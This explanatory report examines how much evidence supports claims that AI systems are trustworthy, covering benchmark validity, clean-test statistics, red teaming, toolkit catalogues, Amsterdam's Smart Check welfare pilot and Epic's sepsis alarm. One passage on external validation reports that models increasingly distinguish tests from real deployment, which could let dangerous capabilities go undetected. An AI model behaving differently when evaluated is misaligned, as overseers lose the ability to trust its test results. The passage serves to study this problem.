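# Evidence Gaps in Implementing and Verifying Trustworthy AI

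## What counts as evidence that an AI system is trustworthy

An AI system is trustworthy if, in actual use, it meets stated requirements such as safety, reliability, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Over the past decade, governments, companies and standards bodies have published lists of these requirements, along with toolkits, audits and tests for meeting them, but few studies show which of these methods work. Gathering, checking and communicating evidence that a system meets a requirement is called assurance.

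*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the rest. It is now revising the framework. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) give a similar list of six requirements, including human oversight, which is not on NIST's list. They find that technical requirements such as accuracy have established measures, while the human-centred ones require judgements about ethics, law and culture.

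Researchers use the vocabulary of trustworthy AI inconsistently. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 and found researchers evenly split between using "bias" to mean unfair discrimination and using it to mean a technical component of an algorithm. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness itself is a contested concept. Evaluators can therefore check a claim that a system is trustworthy only after someone specifies the requirement, the use, and the level of performance that would count as meeting the requirement.

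Trustworthiness is easier to test in some AI systems than in others. An older machine-learning system does one defined task, such as scoring a patient's risk or ranking job applicants, so a tester can usually say what a right answer would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that performs a wide variety of tasks. The most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the products built on them, are called frontier systems. Because no single task defines general-purpose AI, developers test abstract skills such as "reasoning" and assume that these will carry over to whatever users do. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) attributes this practice to the absence of concrete use cases.

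### Evidence about a system and evidence about a practice

People often confuse the question of whether a particular system behaves as claimed with the question of whether a method improves systems or finds their faults. In large lawsuits, for example, lawyers use software to search for relevant documents. They label a sample by hand and calculate the share of relevant documents that the software found. The result is evidence about a system, because it measures how that software performed on those documents.

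*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports a test of AI tools that check the citations in legal briefs. Researchers planted errors in the briefs so that they knew how many there were to find. The most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. These results are evidence about a practice, and a law firm can use them to judge how much to rely on a pass from such a checker, whatever the brief.

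A finding about an AI system is only as reliable as the practice that produced it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no harmful output from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the campaign would also draw harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the same result cuts the odds by only a third. If both rates are 90%, the odds don't change. To measure the real rates, a laboratory needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and must record how often its testers bring that ability out. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report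 the rate.

Most research on responsible AI practices studies how practitioners work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies that used interviews, surveys, workshops and similar work with practitioners. According to the review, toolkits and guidelines have spread, but practitioners still lack training, organisational support and tools that fit their daily work. This is good evidence of what people in companies do and what gets in their way, but interviews with the people who build AI systems cannot show whether those systems are any fairer or safer.

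### Documents and procedures

Much of what organisations offer as evidence consists of policies, training records, checklists and sign-offs. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification, calls this internal work "responsible AI" and reserves "trustworthy AI" for results that outsiders can verify. It draws a comparison with buying a car, where the buyer relies on safety tests, production certificates and the record of incidents on the road rather than the dealer's word that the factory followed best practice.

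The New York courts are an example of procedure standing in for evidence. Under a model rule that judges may adopt from June 2026, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the text carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. To follow this rule sensibly, a lawyer would need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how badly, and how likely a reader is to notice. The official documents call for error rates, but Williams, who analysed the court system's AI rules and related guidelines, found no body of research that could supply them.

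Instead, the documents prescribe training, checklists, pilot projects and human review. Bar association guidance makes legal aid organisations responsible for tracking their own error rates, although they are among the offices least equipped to do so. The court system's technology division approves tools for staff, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task.

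In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case from Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations (material the AI had made up) even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The court's response included another procedure, an order to attend training courses. A single failure does not prove the policy useless, since it may have stopped other errors. Nobody can tell whether the policy works without a count of errors with and without it.

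A policy is evidence of who was responsible and what they undertook to do, and an investigator can check conduct against it. It cannot show that the steps people took worked, and some steps could not have worked however diligently people took them. For example, a lawyer reviewing the tool's output can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing on the page points to a controlling precedent that the tool left out. As Williams notes, the lawyer has to redo the research to find it.

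Document-search software used in lawsuits is the exception in the legal profession, because courts have accepted it for more than a decade based on its measured reliability. Measurement was possible because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A newly drafted brief doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Researchers have nonetheless begun to measure how reliably AI answers legal questions. In a 2024 study, general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law queries incorrectly, and in a 2025 study, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. These figures apply to the particular products and question sets tested at the time, and newer models may do better or worse on a given lawyer's task.

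### Test scores and construct validity

A test score is evidence of how a system performs on that test's questions. Any broader claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

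Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that some mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) reuse problems from a school competition that forbids calculators. The numbers in these problems were chosen to be easy to handle on paper, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large ones. With 29 expert reviewers, the team examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is intended to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

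Results from a sound benchmark can support a narrow claim about a model without supporting a broader one. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score about 65%. In their judgement, a high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim the same for specialised science in general, a developer would need to test more fields and include open-ended questions. The claim that the model has graduate-level reasoning ability is largely unsupported, because GPQA has no puzzles, no philosophy and no comparison with other tests of reasoning.

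### What a clean test result allows

A further problem is that the best possible result of a safety test is often zero failures, which does not show that the risk is zero. Surgeons faced this problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations without a single complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after n cases with no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, for n above 30.

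If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the upper bound, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

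So a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in up to 0.03% of uses. For a product used a million times a day, that is as many as 300 failures daily. The true number may be lower, even zero, but the tests alone cannot narrow it further. The last column below, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a system that fails once in 10,000 uses (100 times a day at this volume) passes every test.

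| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure rate goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.58% | up to about 5,800 | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | up to about 1,400 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30 | under 0.1% |

Under Kaur's analysis, such tests can still be useful for more frequent harms. If an unsafe model would produce a harm once in a hundred prompts, 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. For rare and severe harms, the number of tests needed runs into the hundreds of thousands.

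The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and that the scoring catches failures when they occur. The tests may not be independent, because benchmark writers tend to produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 10,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the 300 possible failures a day become about 1,000. The scoring can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any "zero events" report how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

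Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose that all 10,000 clean tests were in English, that a tenth of the million daily uses are in other languages, and that the system fails at one in twenty of those. It will then fail 5,000 times a day, so the bound of 300 is wrong. More tests in English would not help. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test questions to the questions users ask. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that statistical certificates for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, likewise hold only under assumptions that the audits do not test, and that the main danger is that people read them as unconditional.

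Kaur also checked the resemblance directly by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the prompts' designers meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

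### External validation

External validation means testing a system on data or at sites that played no part in building it, preferably through people independent of its maker. It catches models that have learned the quirks of their training data, and it supports the claim that performance carries over to the places tested. NIST asks for something close to this, saying that accuracy measurements should use realistic test sets that are representative of expected use.

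An older system might be moved to a handful of new sites, such as other hospitals or employers, but for a frontier system almost every use is a new site. A lawyer may use a tool tuned to one state's law to draft a filing for another, and no published test will have covered that combination. Williams proposes software that would let each office run a standard evaluation on its own files. Even those results may be unreliable, however. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider finding that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards.

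### Outcomes and comparison groups

A system can perform well at every site and still leave people no better off, because staff ignore its output or trust it when they should not. Outcome evidence addresses this by comparing what happens to people when a system is in use with what would have happened without it. Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the system, so they need a comparison group.

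A count of harmful events can mislead without a control group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller and watch for liver problems. By the rule of three, finding no cases would have put the risk below 2.4 per thousand. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, because some patients in any such population develop liver trouble. Those cases would have looked like harm from the drug unless a similar number appeared in patients who didn't receive it, so the researchers added a control group of about the same size.

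Some control groups provide stronger evidence than others. In a drug study, patients whose doctors chose another painkiller may have been healthier or sicker to begin with, and that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the drug. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so a randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that a system caused a result.

Whether an AI tool meets the standard also depends on what it is compared with. A firm with experienced lawyers would compare an AI drafting tool with their own work, but for many poorer litigants the alternative is no help at all. Low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The same tool could therefore fail the first comparison and pass the second. Such comparisons are scarce enough in law that the general counsel of one legal services organisation, testifying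 at a bar association hearing, relied on a study of chatbots answering medical questions.

A trial describes one version of a system in one setting, and the developer may have replaced that version before the results appear. This delay contributes to the policy dilemma of whether to act early or wait for proof. Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a trial has 1,250 people in the treated group and none of them is seriously injured, it still cannot rule out an injury that affects one person in 500.

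### Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means systematically recording a system's actual use. Only this record is large enough to show very rare failures, and only it can show what changes after release, as users find new purposes for the system and its maker updates it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, which has mandatory incident reporting, and with medicines, whose makers must track adverse events after approval. They write that the United States has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

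Collections of incidents are a weaker substitute. They prove that a kind of failure happens, but they omit failures that nobody noticed or reported. They also don't record how often the systems were used, so they can't give a failure rate. One public database, which Williams cites, lists more than 2,290 court cases involving AI hallucinations. AI use in court filings has climbed steeply over the same few years. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share with text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The number of cases could therefore have kept growing even if the tools had become considerably more reliable.

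## Tools and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and Amsterdam's attempt to follow them

Universities, companies and governments have produced hundreds of tools for making AI trustworthy. In this field, "tool" covers bias-testing software, checklists, codes of conduct and even staff training. Several groups have surveyed these tools since 2023, and none found much evidence of which ones work.

### Surveys of the tools

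RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, commissioned by the British government, identified more than 230 tools from the UK and the US by searching documents and databases, interviewing experts and collecting further examples online. About 70% were American and 28% British, according to OECD's *Circle of trust*, an article about the study. The American tools were more often technical, dealing with the model itself, while the British ones more often set out procedures. RAND found only limited evidence that anyone had formally assessed the tools. Some developers may have tested theirs without publishing the results, but organisations can't use unpublished results to choose a tool.

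The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of the largest collections of tools for trustworthy AI. Responsible Ai UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, says the collection lists more than 1,000 tools but does not assess their relevance or effectiveness. The programme found little evidence that organisations use any of them widely.

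Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Software also collects open-source projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, based on how many people have copied or bookmarked them. ChatGPT labels each project with the principles it serves, and people then review the labels. The OECD says it vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it also says in a disclaimer that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools. The vetting therefore seems to cover the descriptions, not how well the tools work.

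The OECD removes entries from its catalogue if nobody has updated them for two years. By July 2025 the number of entries had fallen to 939, after some frameworks were removed in a review. Many of the entries added by August 2026 deal with generative AI and agents. One toolkit turns principles into release procedures for such systems, and another uses a panel of small language models to evaluate a system's responses while people are using it. Another recent addition is software that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The OECD still shows no ratings of effectiveness, so a listing is evidence only that a tool exists and that someone has recently updated its entry.

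Some official tools contain methods that researchers have criticised. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed tools from governments and international bodies for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had shown to be problematic. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample as 18 tools, so 38% is about seven.

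One of the methods, the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. Under this rule, a hiring process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Kaye told VentureBeat that tools in Singapore, India and elsewhere apply the rule to decisions unrelated to employment, where nobody has justified that threshold. The US Government Accountability Office has held up IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as guidance, but the toolkit includes a bias-removal technique based on research that scholars have sharply criticized.

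Eighteen tools are too few to estimate the share of faulty tools worldwide, and the count of seven treats a tool that merely mentions a faulty method the same as one built around it. The count does show that a government's name on a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the method. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 items in the OECD catalogue with the same problem. Chile is a partial exception because, under its rules for government purchases of AI, agencies are to evaluate the fairness measure as well as the system.

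Governments seldom evaluate their wider AI programmes either. For *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Susan Ariel Aaronson of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, reviewed the 814 AI initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported to the OECD by August 2022. Removing duplicates and blank entries left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, but Aaronson found only four evaluations. Another 27 initiatives had no link to an evaluation, and eight linked to a descriptive report instead. Aaronson judged the four evaluations useful and credible, though not completely independent.

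The OECD replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had begun decades ago. Few of the initiatives dealt directly with trustworthy AI, and most aimed to build a country's AI industry and skills. The study is therefore better evidence of how governments treat their AI programmes in general than of whether a particular tool works.

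### What practitioners think of the tools

Deng reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, which describe a shortage of training and organisational support. In a study by Responsible AI UK, researchers from three British universities gave delivery managers at the technology company Kainos a set of cards covering 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions to discuss and actions to consider. The managers used the cards in their projects and answered a survey every week for eight weeks.

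They liked the cards. Handling a physical card engaged people more than reading points on a board, and the questions led teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job. The managers also worried about the extra time and clients' reactions. Kainos came to believe that the approach could improve results overall, even if it did not speed up the work. These are opinions from people who had used the tool, which most tools lack, but they are not tests of the software the teams produced.

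Amsterdam's welfare department applied many of the recommended methods to a single software system, measured the results on real applicants, and let outsiders examine those results.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes turn up at the applicant's home. Payments may arrive late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

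In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people for investigation and to be right about more of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

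Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles in the childcare benefits system, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Much of what is known about Smart Check comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the data and methods. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the *MIT Technology Review* article, draws on interviews with the people involved.

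Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the reporters' knowledge. The reporters had to place some trust in the city's results. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

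Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that people can inspect more easily than most. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 led to further investigation. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

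The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had already picked these cases out as suspicious, so they were not typical applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label in different ways. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group in the past, the model could learn the same bias.

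The city took most of the precautions that guidelines recommend. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted academics and the consulting firm Deloitte, and arranged for an employee to check each flag before a full investigation began. It also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. The council's criticism led the team to drop several variables, including age. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

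### Choosing a measure of fairness

To see how the model would do in practice, the team ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. There are several ways to compare wrong flags between groups, and they can point in opposite directions. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

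| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

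No adjustment could have removed all these gaps at once. The false discovery rate is the false positive share divided by the share flagged (for Dutch applicants, 13.7 ÷ 34.6 gives 39.6%). If two groups have the same false positive share, their false discovery rates can match only if the model also flags both groups equally often. A useful model will flag one group more often if that group's applications contain more errors. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones.

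The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency.

By that measure, the first results were poor. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

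### How reweighting works

The team tried to remove the bias against people with a migration background by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts when the model learns. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications as worth investigating. A model trained on these cases will learn that anything associated with a non-Western nationality is a sign of risk. To break the association, the team can choose weights that make each group look as if half its applications were worth investigating:

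| Group | Label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western | Not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Each weight is the desired number of cases divided by the actual number, so 50 ÷ 40 gives 1.25. During training, an error on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as an error on a case with a weight of 0.83. The model doesn't receive anyone's nationality, but relying on facts that tend to go with nationality now reduces its training error less. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions.

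Reweighting does not correct mislabelled cases. If staff had wrongly labelled ten of the non-Western applications as suspicious, all ten mistakes would still be in the data, each with a little less influence. The weights also come from past cases, so they may not produce the same balance among new applicants.

On the test data, reweighting made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the team had wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

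But reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates, as one would expect from the arithmetic. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people from the start, and that reweighting widened this gap too. The city had not noticed because it left parenthood out of its bias analysis. It also had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that equal results for two large groups could hide unfair treatment of smaller ones, such as women with a migration background.

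Before the pilot, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, now lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes these claims but not the results of the pilot.

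### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications over several months in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

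The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports believes that the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part in the 22% gap between women and men, so the gap could be weak or fairly strong evidence of bias, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the men, that would be 40 men and about 49 women, and a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about one time in 28.

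It is also unclear how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, which would allow a direct comparison on the same cases. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants. The pilot showed that the model was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers, Dutch nationals and women, but without a direct comparison, nobody can say which was more biased.

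The city's account is more favourable. It reports on Openresearch.amsterdam that the final evaluation found the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This contradicts the journalists' account of performance, which is easier to check because they published their code and the totals they received, while the city's summary gives no figures. The two accounts of bias conflict less than they seem to, because the data can show a gap that is too uncertain to prove discrimination.

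### Why the city stopped

The project team wanted to keep testing and improving the model, for perhaps another 12 months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

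Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not cause unintended discrimination, and could not say with certainty that the model met this condition. Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

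A pilot of 1,600 applications could not have shown for certain whether the model was biased. Even an unbiased model would have shown some gaps between groups by chance, and a larger pilot would only have narrowed the range of bias consistent with the data. To make a decision, the city needed to say in advance how large a gap it would accept and how sure it had to be. It could also have used the pilot to test whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers.

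When the pilot ended, caseworkers took over the screening again, with the biases the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this part of the decision difficult, since going back to the old process was also a choice. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed publication several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

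### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, the safeguards worked. The city tested the model for bias before anyone depended on it, tried it on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped. It discovered that its caseworkers were biased too, which nobody had measured before, and it was more open about its failed project than most public bodies have been about theirs.

De Zwart takes the opposite view. He told the reporters that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. On this reading, the assessments and consultations gave officials unwarranted confidence. Deloitte and the city's data protection advisers approved the project. The main objections came from the Participation Council and de Zwart, and the city proceeded despite them.

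The evidence supports the critics about the steps before the pilot. The bias tests and the reweighting suggested that the model was fair and more accurate than staff, and the live results supported neither claim. But monitoring the model in use, which is also a recommended practice, exposed the problem. A city that took the same steps but skipped this monitoring would have described the model as fair in its register and had no reason to doubt it.

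A live pilot puts real applicants through the needless investigations that it counts. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam could have reduced the harm by first running the model on live applications without using its output. Caseworkers would have made the decisions, and investigators would have checked random samples of the applications that the model and the caseworkers had each passed over. This would also have settled how the model compared with the caseworkers.

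Some of the objections would have applied even to a fair and accurate model. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. The Participation Council thought that scoring every applicant was an intrusion out of proportion to the problem. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet residents in person.

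### What a single pilot can show

The pilot is evidence about only one system, the reweighted version of Smart Check with a threshold of 0.56, during a few months of 2023. It is better evidence about that system than the earlier tests, because it came from the people and conditions that the claims were about. It also shows that following the guidelines does not ensure a fair system, even when the organisation is careful.

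The pilot cannot show how often reweighting fails. To estimate that, researchers would need results from many systems with and without reweighting, measured in the same way after launch. The pilot also cannot separate the possible causes of this failure. The unrepresentative training data, the threshold, a change in who was applying, the reweighting and chance may all have contributed, and Lighthouse Reports considers the drop in performance hard to attribute. The cause matters for other cities. If the problem was the training data, a city could keep the method and start with a random sample of applications, but better data would not be enough if reweighting itself tends to overcorrect.

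Comparable results from elsewhere are hard to find. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the journalists found the bias themselves. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

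## Hospital sepsis alarms and AI in breast screening

Medicine has long-established methods for testing whether a treatment works, but hospitals don't always apply them to software. Hundreds of American hospitals installed an AI alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, before independent researchers had published a test of it. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI.

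One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but doctors often can't tell at first who has sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

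### Measures of accuracy

Once a hospital has set the threshold, three proportions describe the alarm's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or later develop sepsis, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate from the Amsterdam case.

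A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

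### The vendor's figures and the Michigan test

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, in its own documents and in data reported with researchers from other health systems.

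In 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the threshold the hospital used, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

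The 12% follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the rate of sepsis, which was about 7% (6.6% before further rounding). In 1,000 typical hospitalisations, the model would produce these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 22 (12%) have sepsis. As a formula, the percentage is (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934). The model wrongly flags only 17% of the patients without sepsis, but they outnumber the patients with sepsis 14 to 1.

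A hospital therefore can't assume that a predictive value measured elsewhere will hold for its own patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about a third of alerts would be correct if 20% of patients had sepsis, but only about 4% if 2% had it. The negative predictive value of 95% also means little. It is the share of patients without an alert who didn't have sepsis, and 93% of all patients didn't have it.

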